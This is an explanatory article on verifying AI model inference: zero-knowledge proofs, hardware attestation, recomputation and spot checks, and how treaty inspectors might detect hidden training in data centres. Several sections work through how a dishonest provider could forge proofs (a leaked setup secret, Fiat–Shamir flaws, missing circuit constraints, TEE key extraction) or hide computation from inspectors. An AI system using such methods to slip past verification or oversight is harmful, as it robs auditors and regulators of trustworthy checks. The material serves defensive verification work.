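Readers can usually compare the formal statement of a well-known theorem with the informal one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. People wrote only the line that states the theorem. To find out what the code proves, a reader can start with that line and the definitions it uses. The lender's certificate also has a short formal statement, that the gap on a particular dataset is below 5 points, but experts do not agree that this is what "fair" means.

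### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues propose training models to prove their own answers. For a question x, the model gives an answer y. A separate checking program V then asks follow-up questions and accepts or rejects the answer. V must satisfy the following condition for every question, every wrong answer y and every possible model:

Pr[V accepts y] ≤ s

where s is a very small number. This is soundness again, but it now applies to the answer itself and not to the computation behind it. It holds even if the model knows exactly how V works and has unlimited computing power. A customer with such a program would not need to know which model answered.

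As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it was right. If the answer for 84 and 30 is 6, for instance, the numbers −1 and 3 are enough to prove it:

84 · (−1) + 30 · 3 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. The program only has to check this equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers.

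Training can begin with the model imitating successful exchanges with V. The model can then attempt new questions, and training reinforces its behaviour whenever V accepts. This second stage would not work alone for a model that never succeeds, because there would be no accepted answers to reinforce.

The trained model can still make mistakes, and it can fail to prove a correct answer. If V accepts a share β of its answers, at least a share β − s of all its answers is correct. When V rejects an answer, the customer can ask again or try another model.

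The method's main limitation is that people have to write V by hand for each task, which requires a precise definition of a correct answer. Arithmetic and formal mathematics have such definitions, but nobody has one for a good contract summary, and whether a loan applicant will repay depends on events that have not happened yet.

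## What must be trusted for a proof to be sound and private?

A verifier who accepts a proof of inference assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, that nobody kept a copy of the secret used in the setup, that the hash function's output is unpredictable, and that the software has no serious bugs. If any of these assumptions fails, a dishonest provider may be able to get a proof accepted for an answer that the committed model never gave. Keeping the weights secret depends on partly different assumptions, so a system can lose soundness and still keep the weights private.

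### Hard problems and quantum computers

Pairing-based systems such as Groth16 rely on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem being hard. Computing the number s from a curve point G and the point s · G should be infeasible. In KZG, s is the secret from the setup, and the points are public.

A large quantum computer could find s with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. In March 2026, Google estimated that breaking one common form of elliptic-curve cryptography would take 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits and more than two million Toffoli gates, a type of logical operation. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that experts had previously expected to need at least 20 times as many qubits. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits.

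Ordinary computers may also be a threat. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, and the research is not public. Three US agencies had already urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. After the announcement, Cloudflare's chief executive warned that systems based on elliptic curves could be at risk, according to *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026).

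The next day, the Ethereum Foundation urged users of the privacy app Tornado Cash to withdraw their money. The foundation said that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system that such apps use (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Tornado Cash relies on Groth16 proofs, which use pairings, so other providers that use pairings may not be able to wait for the first large quantum computer before replacing them.

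Anyone who could compute s could forge proofs for any output. Proofs that customers received before anyone could do this would still be good evidence, if the customers could show when they received them. Old proofs would usually also hide the weights, because the random values that disguise them in Groth16 and similar systems work even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

Hash-based systems should remain secure against quantum computers. They fail if someone can find two inputs with the same hash, because a provider could then switch weights without changing its commitment. Quantum computers speed up this search, but designers can compensate with longer hashes. The US standards body NIST has a post-quantum signature standard that relies only on hash functions, and OpenAI and Anthropic said that their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. But some proof systems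 use newer hash functions that take little computation to prove inside a circuit, and cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in them. *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) describes Microsoft's Magnetar, one of the newer general-purpose systems with quantum-resistant security.

### A leaked setup secret

Someone who kept s from a KZG setup could forge proofs without breaking any mathematics. Suppose s is 5 and a provider has committed to f(X) = X² + 1, so the commitment encodes f(5) = 26. The true value at 3 is 10, but the provider wants to claim 12. It computes

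(26 − 12) / (5 − 3) = 7

and sends an encoding of 7 as the quotient. The verifier checks that 7 · (5 − 3) equals 26 − 12, which it does, and accepts the false value. The same trick works for any value at any point, so the provider could claim whatever it liked about its weights. The forged proof would look like a real one. The leak would not help a competitor read the weights from properly disguised proofs.

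This is why a group of people creates s together. Each participant multiplies it by a private random number, so nobody can reconstruct s if at least one participant destroys their number without leaking it. Ethereum's KZG setup, which ended in 2023, had more than 140,000 contributions. An auditor who takes part and destroys their own number does not have to trust the other participants. If the model provider ran the setup alone, everyone else would have to trust the provider to destroy s.

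The setup can also go wrong without a leak. In 2018, a cryptographer working on the cryptocurrency Zcash discovered that its original setup had published values that honest users did not need and a cheater could have used to create counterfeit coins. The developers replaced the proof system later that year. Hash-based systems and Wang's system for proving inference avoid this problem.

### When a hash replaces the verifier

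Fiat–Shamir replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. The usual security analysis treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are completely random and can only be requested one at a time. But a real hash function is a short program that anyone can read and run. Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that ideal models like the random oracle can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice.

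As with Freivalds' check of a matrix product, the prover must not know the verifier's random numbers before it claims an output. Suppose a model's final scores for two tokens are 4 and 9, so it picks the second token. The extension of these scores is 4 + 5u, which is 19 at u = 3. The false scores 22 and 21 would pick the first token, and their extension, 22 − u, is also 19 at u = 3. If the prover knows in advance that the verifier will check the output at u = 3, it can claim the false scores and prove everything else honestly.

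A programmer can accidentally cause this by leaving the output out of the hash. The random number then doesn't depend on the output, so the prover can choose a false output to match it. In 2023, Quang Dao, Jim Miller, Opal Wright and Paul Grubbs reported 36 implementations with such mistakes, across 12 proof systems. The fix is to hash every earlier message and the whole statement, including the commitment, architecture, input and output.

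In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a correct implementation can fail too. Their attack works on a standard GKR-based proof system, whichever hash function it uses. They built a circuit that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash. The circuit can therefore compute the point the verifier will check and produce a wrong output that matches the claimed one at that point. Earlier examples of such failures used protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

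The attack requires the attacker to choose the circuit, so it does not let a provider forge proofs for every GKR circuit. But the three researchers also showed how to convert any circuit into one that computes the same function and lets a cheater "prove" any chosen output. Testing the converted circuit on sample inputs would not reveal the problem. The verifier should therefore generate the circuit from the published architecture with a trusted compiler, or inspect the one the provider supplies.

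Another defence is to use circuits that are too shallow to compute the hash. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a version of Fiat–Shamir that adds a computational puzzle to defend against a broad family of such attacks. Even when the architecture is harmless, a provider could in principle use secret weights to build a hash function into its network, because layers with suitable weights can imitate logic gates. However, common hash functions probably need more successive steps than one pass through a language model allows.

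### How many positions must the verifier check?

Hash-based systems also depend on a question about error-correcting codes. The prover in FRI commits to a list of values that is longer than necessary, and the verifier checks random positions to see whether the list is close to a low-degree polynomial. Let ρ be the rate, which is 1/2 if the list is twice as long as necessary and 1/4 if it is four times as long. Let δ be the share of wrong values above which the test should reject a list. Each check misses such a list with probability at most 1 − δ, so the chance that t checks all miss it is at most

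(1 − δ)ᵗ

A larger δ means fewer checks and a smaller proof. Mathematicians had proved the method secure for δ up to about 1 − √ρ, the Johnson bound. Many projects instead relied on proximity-gap conjectures, according to which δ could go almost up to 1 − ρ, known as capacity. Ignoring smaller sources of error, 128-bit security would need about this many checks:

| Length of the list | Checks at capacity (conjectured) | Checks at the Johnson bound (proven) |
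|---|---|---|
| 2 times the minimum | 128 | 256 |
| 4 times | 64 | 128 |
| 8 times | 43 | 86 |

In November 2025, researchers published six related papers within about a week, and three of them disproved the conjecture in its full form. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the versions that FRI and three related systems, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR, rely on. These results rule out the values of δ closest to capacity. They do not directly provide a way to forge proofs, but the claimed security level of any system that used those values is no longer justified.

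*Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025) calculates the overhead of fixing this. Moving to the nearest values that are still plausible increases proof size and checking time by at most 2 to 3%, while moving to values with a full proof of security roughly doubles both. Proving time hardly changes in either case.

Researchers have since proved more. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) obtains the best possible gaps when the prover evaluates its polynomial at random positions, but practical systems use regularly spaced positions, which make the calculations faster. *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026) proves one of the required properties beyond the Johnson bound for any set of positions. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo,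 September 2026) goes further, with results for any positions in a prime field.

Jeronimo's theorem applies to "every sufficiently large" list, but a designer needs an exact error bound for lists of the size in use. A theorem about prime fields also does not automatically cover the fields used in many fast systems, which are built from several copies of a small prime field. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) reviews the remaining problems, and the Ethereum Foundation has announced a Proximity Prize for solving them.

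The Ethereum Foundation decided not to rely on conjectures for its own blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the foundation accepts 100-bit security for now but wants 128-bit provable security by the end of 2026, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes.

### Missing constraints

Most known failures come from programming mistakes, not from broken mathematics. In 2024, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues analysed 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems. About 96% of those in circuits came from missing constraints, meaning the circuit did not check something it should have. For instance, if a circuit leaves out a range check used in rounding, a cheater can pass off a wrong quotient as the right one.

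Ordinary testing rarely finds these mistakes, because an honest prover supplies the right quotient whether or not the circuit checks it, so every honest proof passes. To find them, a tester has to try to prove a false statement.

In a recent example, Google wanted to keep the algorithm behind its quantum estimate secret, so it published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. Bischoff reports that a team led by Keegan Ryan found the same proof method could prove false claims, such as that the algorithm needed no Toffoli gates. Google corrected the flaw in April 2026.

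AI systems now find such flaws too. Chaliasos and Pham reported in *AI meets Cryptography 2* (July 2026) that their AI auditor, zkao, had found a critical mistake in a library for OpenVM, a zkVM. To speed up a check on pairings, the library accepted a helper value from the prover but did not properly test whether it belonged to the right subfield, a smaller set of numbers inside the field. A cheater could therefore make any false pairing equation pass. The proof system itself was sound, so only programs that used the library were at risk. People confirmed the mistake, and OpenVM fixed it in version 1.6.0. Attackers can use the same kind of tool, so a provider has good reason to search its own code first.

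Formal verification can rule out whole classes of mistakes. Developers can prove that a circuit's constraints allow only the correct output for each input, which would expose any missing constraint that lets a wrong answer through. Mohnblatt's firm, ZK Security, has built an open-source tool called Clean for writing formally verified circuits.

Researchers can also verify the theory behind a system. Succinct, a company, designed VEIL to add zero-knowledge to certain hash-based proof systems while slowing proving by only about 3%. VEIL's security depends on thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude formalised the main theorems in Lean. Dalal considers this strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review, because reviewers can also question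 the assumptions. Code can still be wrong when the theorem behind it has been verified, so FlashProve's team also proved a theorem about its Lean verifier.

A second, independent verifier helps because a false proof then passes only if flaws in both programs let it through. This works best if different people wrote the two programs. If both teams followed the same faulty specification, both programs will accept the same false proofs.

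### What zero-knowledge does and does not hide

A zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights, but the architecture is usually public, so competitors can see the number and size of the layers. A provider could hide some of this by using a larger, standard circuit and leaving parts of it unused, but proving would take more computation.

Proving time can also leak information. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Dan Boneh and Kenneth Paterson showed that the time needed to make a Zcash proof depended on the secret payment amount, because the prover did less work when more of the amount's digits were zero. A model provider can avoid this by releasing proofs at fixed intervals.

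The model's answers can reveal much more than the proof. A language model computes its final scores by multiplying a matrix by a short list of numbers. If the list has 4,096 numbers and the model scores 128,256 tokens, all possible sets of scores lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions. Someone who collects a few thousand complete sets of scores can work out the width of the model and, up to a change of coordinates, the final matrix. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this idea to extract the final matrix of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, even though OpenAI's interface did not give them complete sets of scores. A provider should therefore include only the chosen token in the public statement and keep the scores in the witness.

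Even then, competitors can train an imitation of the model on its answers, and they could use valid proofs to check that the answers came from the right model. Answers can also repeat passages from the training data.

The prover needs the weights to make a proof. If a provider pays another company to do its proving, that company can normally read the weights.

Zero-knowledge also does not hide the customer's prompt from the provider, which has to run the model on it. A law firm that sends a confidential contract still has to trust the provider with the text. Two other techniques can keep the prompt private. With fully homomorphic encryption, the provider computes on encrypted text and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. With secure multi-party computation, the customer splits each number representing the prompt between several companies. To multiply a secret 7 by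 5, the customer could send 3 to one company and 4 to another. Each company multiplies its number by 5, and the customer adds the results, 15 and 20, to get 35. Neither company learns the 7 unless they share their numbers.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have applied both techniques to language models, but with significant overhead. In multi-party computation, much of this overhead is communication, because the companies have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two hidden numbers. Neither technique by itself proves that the provider used the right model. If a customer wanted both privacy and a proof of inference, the proof would add overhead to the encrypted computation, which is already much slower than running the model normally.

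## How do proofs compare with other ways of checking inference?

A verifier who accepts a zero-knowledge proof of inference has to trust the mathematics, the setup and the software, but not the provider. However, FlashProve, one of the fastest proof systems, needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving needs to read the same text. Other checks need much less computation, but the verifier has to trust something else, such as a chip maker, an auditor or a pattern that researchers have observed but cannot prove.

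### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip. It encrypts data while the chip works on them, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change them. It can also attest which software it runs, by signing a report that outsiders can check. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs do this together. A provider could use them as follows:

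1. The processor starts a virtual machine in encrypted memory and computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The GPU signs a report about its own state. It releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after the reports pass a check.
3. The software loads the weights, confirms that they match the published commitment and runs the model.
4. The processor signs a report that contains hashes of the software, the prompt and the reply.
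5. The customer checks the signatures against the chip makers' public keys and compares the hashes.

Anyone can do the last step without seeing the weights. However, no one can tell from a hash alone what the software does, so someone has to read the code and confirm that it checks the weights.

The protection can slow inference very little. Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model on four of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and lost about 1.5% of the throughput. With standard software settings, the loss can reach 30 to 40%, mainly because encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a job. In a test program with 181 jobs per step, encryption made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the processor combined the jobs into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company. Nvidia reports similar results, though it also sells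 the technology.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current TEEs are usually impractical for models whose weights take up several terabytes. The eight GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's machine have about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, so such a model would need several machines, and they did not measure the overhead of protecting traffic between machines. Older GPUs also encrypt less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, while the newer B100 encrypts both.

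The main weakness is that the provider may own the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker puts a device between the processor and its memory, records the traffic and extracts secret keys, including those used to sign attestation reports, according to SecurityWeek. A provider with those keys could run any model without protection and still produce a valid report for the approved one.

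*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers forged an Intel attestation report with nonsensical hashes, which passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD say their TEEs are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and a software update cannot fix Intel's memory encryption. *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses Intel and Nvidia chips to attest properties of large models, also excludes physical attacks from its security claims.

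Attestation is therefore more convincing if the provider rents its GPUs from an independent cloud company than if it runs its own data centre. With rented GPUs, the customer has to trust the cloud company not to help the provider cheat, and the provider has to trust it not to steal the weights.

### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can repeat the inference, but two honest runs may produce different text. Computers round floating-point numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) is 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010.

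Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and even one GPU can change the order depending on how many other requests it is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the top-scoring token.

Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, which runs the finished text through the model in one pass, as DeepProve does. The auditor checks each token given the text before it instead of comparing whole answers, so one early difference does not affect the rest of the comparison.

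For sampled answers, the auditor and the provider use the same random seed. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. Suppose "blue", "grey" and "clear" score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and the seed produces noise of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 1.3, so the program picks "grey". The auditor's seed produces the same noise, so the auditor also expects "grey". If the provider returned "blue", the auditor would record a gap of 0.3.

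When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match exactly, and rounding explains the few gaps that remain. An altered model that takes less compute to run produces more and larger gaps, but it can still match on more than 95% of tokens, so the auditor has to average over many of them. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each number is the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered model has a higher average gap than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

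| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data reduced to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The small change in the last row was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different types of GPU, which made the gaps in those runs vary more. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

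A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs much less text. The provider sends a compressed copy of some of the model's internal values with its answer, and the auditor compares them with values it computes itself. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. However, it does not check the sampling, so a provider could write any text and then run it through the correct model to get matching values.

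In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B on about 500,000 tokens each. Groq's and Silicon Flow's results were consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference model, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A large gap is therefore evidence that a provider's setup differs from the reference, but not necessarily that its model is worse.

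These tests used a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and needs no seed. A dishonest provider could run the correct model only for such requests. To check ordinary sampled answers, the auditor needs the provider to share its seeds and sampling method.

Recomputation adds almost no work for the provider, and an auditor can limit its own work by checking a random sample. But the auditor needs the weights. If the model is secret, customers have to trust the auditor's result, and the provider has to trust the auditor to keep the weights secret.

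### Opening a small part of the calculation

A provider can commit to an entire calculation much faster than it can prove it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use this for a quick check:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to the intermediate values with a Merkle tree.
2. The verifier picks a random number from the output layer.
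3. The provider reveals that number, the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it and the weights that connect them. It also sends the hashes that link all of these to its commitments.
4. The verifier recalculates the chosen number, picks one of the numbers that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

For Llama-2 7B, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation, and the verifier needed about 12 milliseconds to check a path. On the same desktop computer, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The path check requires more data to be sent, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

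The method assumes that two models with clearly different outputs also have different intermediate values in many places, a property called trace separation. A random path should then include a mismatch. When Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2 7B with its chat version, the average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge intermediate values that would pass. In one such test, all of the roughly 3.5 million paths they checked exposed the forgery.

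This is good evidence against a provider that simply runs another model, but a provider could instead run the right model and raise the final score of one token to make it the top choice. A path that starts at a random output would find the change only once in 32,000 checks, because Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Always starting at the chosen token would not solve the problem, because the provider could falsify a single value in an earlier layer. In a layer with N values, one path catches a single false value with a probability of at most 1/N. For N = 4,096, the verifier would need about 12,000 paths to catch it 95% of the time.

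The verifier must also take part live, because with Fiat–Shamir a cheating provider could keep changing its commitment until the path missed the false value.

Every check also reveals some of the model's weights. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, 4,096 random paths would reveal about 63% of the weights on average. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving only the path in zero knowledge, which should still be much faster than proving the whole calculation.

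### Test tokens in an encrypted prompt

Customers who already encrypt their prompts can hide a test inside them. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, the customer inserts three tokens at random positions. The model processes these tokens separately from the real prompt, so they do not affect the answer. The customer knows their correct scores from a public list that a trusted party computed, but the provider cannot tell which tokens are the test.

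The scores differ greatly from model to model. Rounding on honest GPUs changed them by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of extra training changed them by at least 471. But a provider that skips one random token from a 128-token prompt with three test tokens still passes 98% of the time.

A second version therefore also adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens, and the customer must recognise that pattern in the output. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. The customer's software recognises the pattern for about 99% of tokens. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would pass on all 128 tokens only 28% of the time, so the customer would have to allow some mismatches.

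With two companies sharing the encrypted calculation, producing one token with Llama-2 7B took 22.1 seconds and checking it took another 0.17 seconds, compared with 369.7 and 1.24 seconds for zkLLM. Generating 100 tokens took 38 minutes, compared with almost ten hours for zkLLM. But the comparison reran zkLLM for every token, whereas FlashProve can prove a whole 1,024-token request in 59 seconds. The hidden test is therefore mainly useful to customers who want to keep their prompts private anyway. It assumes that the weights are public and that the two companies do not share their data with each other.

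### Disputes and hybrids

Dispute-based schemes accept an answer unless somebody challenges it. On blockchains, challengers typically have seven days to rerun the calculation and object (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*).

A referee can settle the dispute without rerunning the model. In a protocol by Anchuri and colleagues, both sides commit to all their intermediate values in order, and each entry includes a hash of everything before it. If two entries match, the two sides therefore agree on the whole calculation up to that point. Suppose the calculation has eight steps and the sides disagree about the last one:

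1. The referee compares step 4. The entries match, so the first disagreement comes later.
2. It compares step 6. The entries differ, so the first disagreement is at step 5 or 6.
3. It compares step 5. The entries match, so the sides first disagree at step 6.
4. The referee calculates step 6 and rejects the side that got it wrong.

A calculation with 50 million values would take about 26 comparisons. The referee always accepts the correct answer if at least one side is honest, but a challenger must first notice a wrong answer, which requires having the weights. The arithmetic must also be exactly repeatable. Otherwise, two honest parties could disagree because of rounding, and the referee would reject one of their answers.

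Chan and colleagues combine three of these methods. The provider runs the model in a TEE, so the customer gets an attested answer immediately. Anyone can challenge the answer afterwards. The system also requires a zero-knowledge proof for a random 1% of answers, in case someone has compromised the hardware. In simulations, the system kept 99% of normal throughput. With FlashProve's overhead, however, proving 1% of answers would add 72 to 94% to the GPU time for reading text.

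### Choosing a method

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Do the weights stay secret? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics and software | 72 to 94 times the GPU time for reading text (FlashProve) | Yes | Anyone |
| TEE attestation | The chip maker and anyone with access to the machine | 1 to 3% of throughput if well configured | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware | Anyone |
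| Recomputation | The auditor | One extra pass per checked answer | Not from the auditor | Anyone with the weights and the seed |
| Opening random paths | That a cheater would run a different model | Milliseconds | No | A verifier who takes part live |
| Hidden test tokens | That the companies do not collude | About 22 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | No, the method assumes public weights | The customer who hid them |
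| Dispute | That at least one honest party checks | Little without a dispute, but a wait of days | Not from challengers | Anyone with the weights |

For a low-value query to an open model, occasional recomputation is enough, because one wrong reply does little harm and a full proof could cost more than the answer is worth. If the model is secret, attestation is the cheapest option that lets customers check for themselves.

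A confidential audit often involves two secrets, the provider's weights and the auditor's test questions. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect both if each side trusts the chip maker and neither has physical access to the machine. If the auditor does not trust the hardware, a zero-knowledge proof still hides the weights, but the provider sees the questions.

Two parties with no hardware they both trust can use the referee's protocol if both have the weights and agree on exact arithmetic. If one of them wants to keep its weights secret, a zero-knowledge proof is the only method in the table that would work.

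## What could auditors, regulators and treaty parties do with such proofs?

When Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, the company suggested several uses beyond checking that customers get the model they pay for. Razzaq lists four: detecting tampered servers, showing where a text came from, enforcing a list of approved models, and confirming that chips are being used for inference, which would support limits on the pace of AI development. Constantin adds that independent evaluators could confirm they are testing the model the public uses. Most of these uses concern answers that a provider is willing to prove. Confirming what a data centre's chips are doing is much harder, because inspectors also need to know about computation that nobody has offered a proof for.

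### Confirming that the public gets the evaluated model

Evaluators who work inside a company may test a model directly, without proofs. They must then confirm that the published commitment comes from the same weights, for example by watching the company compute it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get access much like an employee's. Once such an evaluator had confirmed a commitment, customers could use it to check their own answers without access to the company.

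Government evaluators who test a model from outside need proofs of the answers they receive. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model through its API. It would have to check the proofs against the same commitment that ordinary customers use. Otherwise, the provider could give the Commission a more cautious model.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described audits that also keep the evaluator's test questions secret from the developer, since some might be classified. A proof of inference alone cannot keep the questions secret.

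### Detecting a tampered server

An employee or hacker with access to a company's servers could replace the model or alter its replies. The company has the weights, so it could detect this by recomputing a sample of replies, which takes much less computation than proving them. But a machine can check a proof without the weights or a GPU. The company can keep the weights off that machine, so an attacker who took it over could not steal them.

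The checking machine needs its own copy of the commitment and must see the replies exactly as customers receive them. The proof also has to cover the hidden system prompt, because an attacker could change the model's behaviour through the prompt alone. Even then, the check would not reveal that someone had copied the weights, because copying them does not change any replies.

Random spot checks would probably miss an attacker who alters only a few replies. For sensitive tasks, such as an AI agent changing the company's own software, the company could check every reply before acting on it.

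### Attributing text to a model

A signature is enough to show that a provider sent a text. A proof of inference also ties the text to specific weights, so it can show which version of a model could have written a disputed reply.

A valid proof of inference does not show that the model came up with the text. Anyone can ask a model to repeat a sentence and get a proof for a reply that contains only that sentence. Readers therefore need to see the whole prompt, including any system prompt, to judge where the words came from.

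A missing proof is not evidence that a person wrote the text. A student could have a model write an essay and then delete the proof, or change one word so that the proof no longer matches.

### Enforcing a list of approved models

A regulator could publish a Merkle tree of commitments to all the models it has approved. Each provider would then prove that its model's commitment is in the tree, without revealing which model it runs.

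Providers of unapproved models would not volunteer proofs, so the law would have to require them. Spot checks could enforce the requirement, but only for services the regulator knows about. If a company uses an unapproved model internally, no customer can ask for a proof.

The regulator would also have to decide what counts as the same model. Many customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and each fine-tuned copy has a new commitment. Approving the weights also does not limit which tools people connect to the model, and new tools may let it do things it could not do in the regulator's tests.

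### A data centre that proves all its declared inference

Suppose a treaty allows a data centre with 10,000 H100 GPUs to serve customers but not to train models. Over 30 days, the data centre has 7.2 million GPU-hours available. The operator declares inference that takes 4.3 million GPU-hours, or 60% of the total. It commits to every answer and proves the ones inspectors select. All the proofs are valid.

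The inspectors now have good evidence that the approved model produced the declared answers, but they do not know what happened in the other 2.9 million GPU-hours. The GPUs may have been idle, or the operator may have used them for training. At 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic training speed for an H100, the GPUs could have done about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, the operator could reach 10²⁵, the threshold the EU's AI Act uses for models with systemic risk, in a little over ten weeks.

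An operator could train another model on nearby hardware without invalidating any of the proofs, because each one only shows that a particular computation took place. Even if the operator proved every answer it gave to customers, the inspectors would still know nothing about the training.

Comparing the declared work with the data centre's capacity would help, but the operator could exaggerate how long its inference takes. If it claims that each GPU processes 5,000 tokens per second, the declared work fills 6,000 GPUs. If better software lets each GPU process 8,000, the same work needs only 3,750 GPUs, and the operator can secretly use the other 2,250. The inspectors would have to measure the speed themselves and repeat the test as software improved.

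Some inference also contributes to training. The operator could pose as its own customer, have the approved model write millions of answers, and train a new model on them at another site. Inspectors would therefore need to know who received the answers and how the recipients used them.

### Accounting for the rest of the hardware

To rule out secret training, inspectors have to account for every chip. They could combine several kinds of measurement:

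| Measurement | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | Missing or extra GPUs | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Memory challenges | Memory in use for undeclared work | Work between challenges |
| Power sensors | Supposedly idle GPUs that are busy | Training that draws as much power as inference |
| Network monitoring | The heavy traffic between machines in large training runs | Traffic inside a machine |

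Memory is useful to measure because training needs more of it. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser, while inference at 16-bit precision needs only two bytes for the weights. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined a proposal that uses memory challenges or cryptographic proofs that a chip has erased its memory. A simple challenge could work as follows:

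1. The inspectors fill the memory that the declared model does not need with random data, which the operator cannot compress.
2. At an unpredictable time, they send a new random number and ask for a hash of that number together with the stored data.
3. They set a deadline too short for the operator to fetch the data from somewhere else.

A correct answer shows that the random data occupied the memory at that moment, so the operator could not have been using that memory for training. But the inspectors cannot fill all of the memory, because the operator needs some for customers' conversations.

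Power sensors could check whether GPUs are idle. An H100 draws roughly 100 watts when idle and up to 700 when busy, so the 4,000 supposedly idle GPUs in the example should draw about 0.4 megawatts, compared with up to 2.8 if they were busy. Distinguishing training from busy inference is harder. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early work on this at the workshop. Because power readings are coarse, they reveal less about a company's secrets, which can help in international inspections.

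Network traffic gives more specific evidence. When several copies of a 405-billion-parameter model train together, they must combine their gradients at each step, about 810 gigabytes per copy at two bytes per parameter. Replies to customers take only a few bytes per token. But serving a large model can also require a lot of traffic between machines, so inspectors would need to know how the operator has split the model across them.

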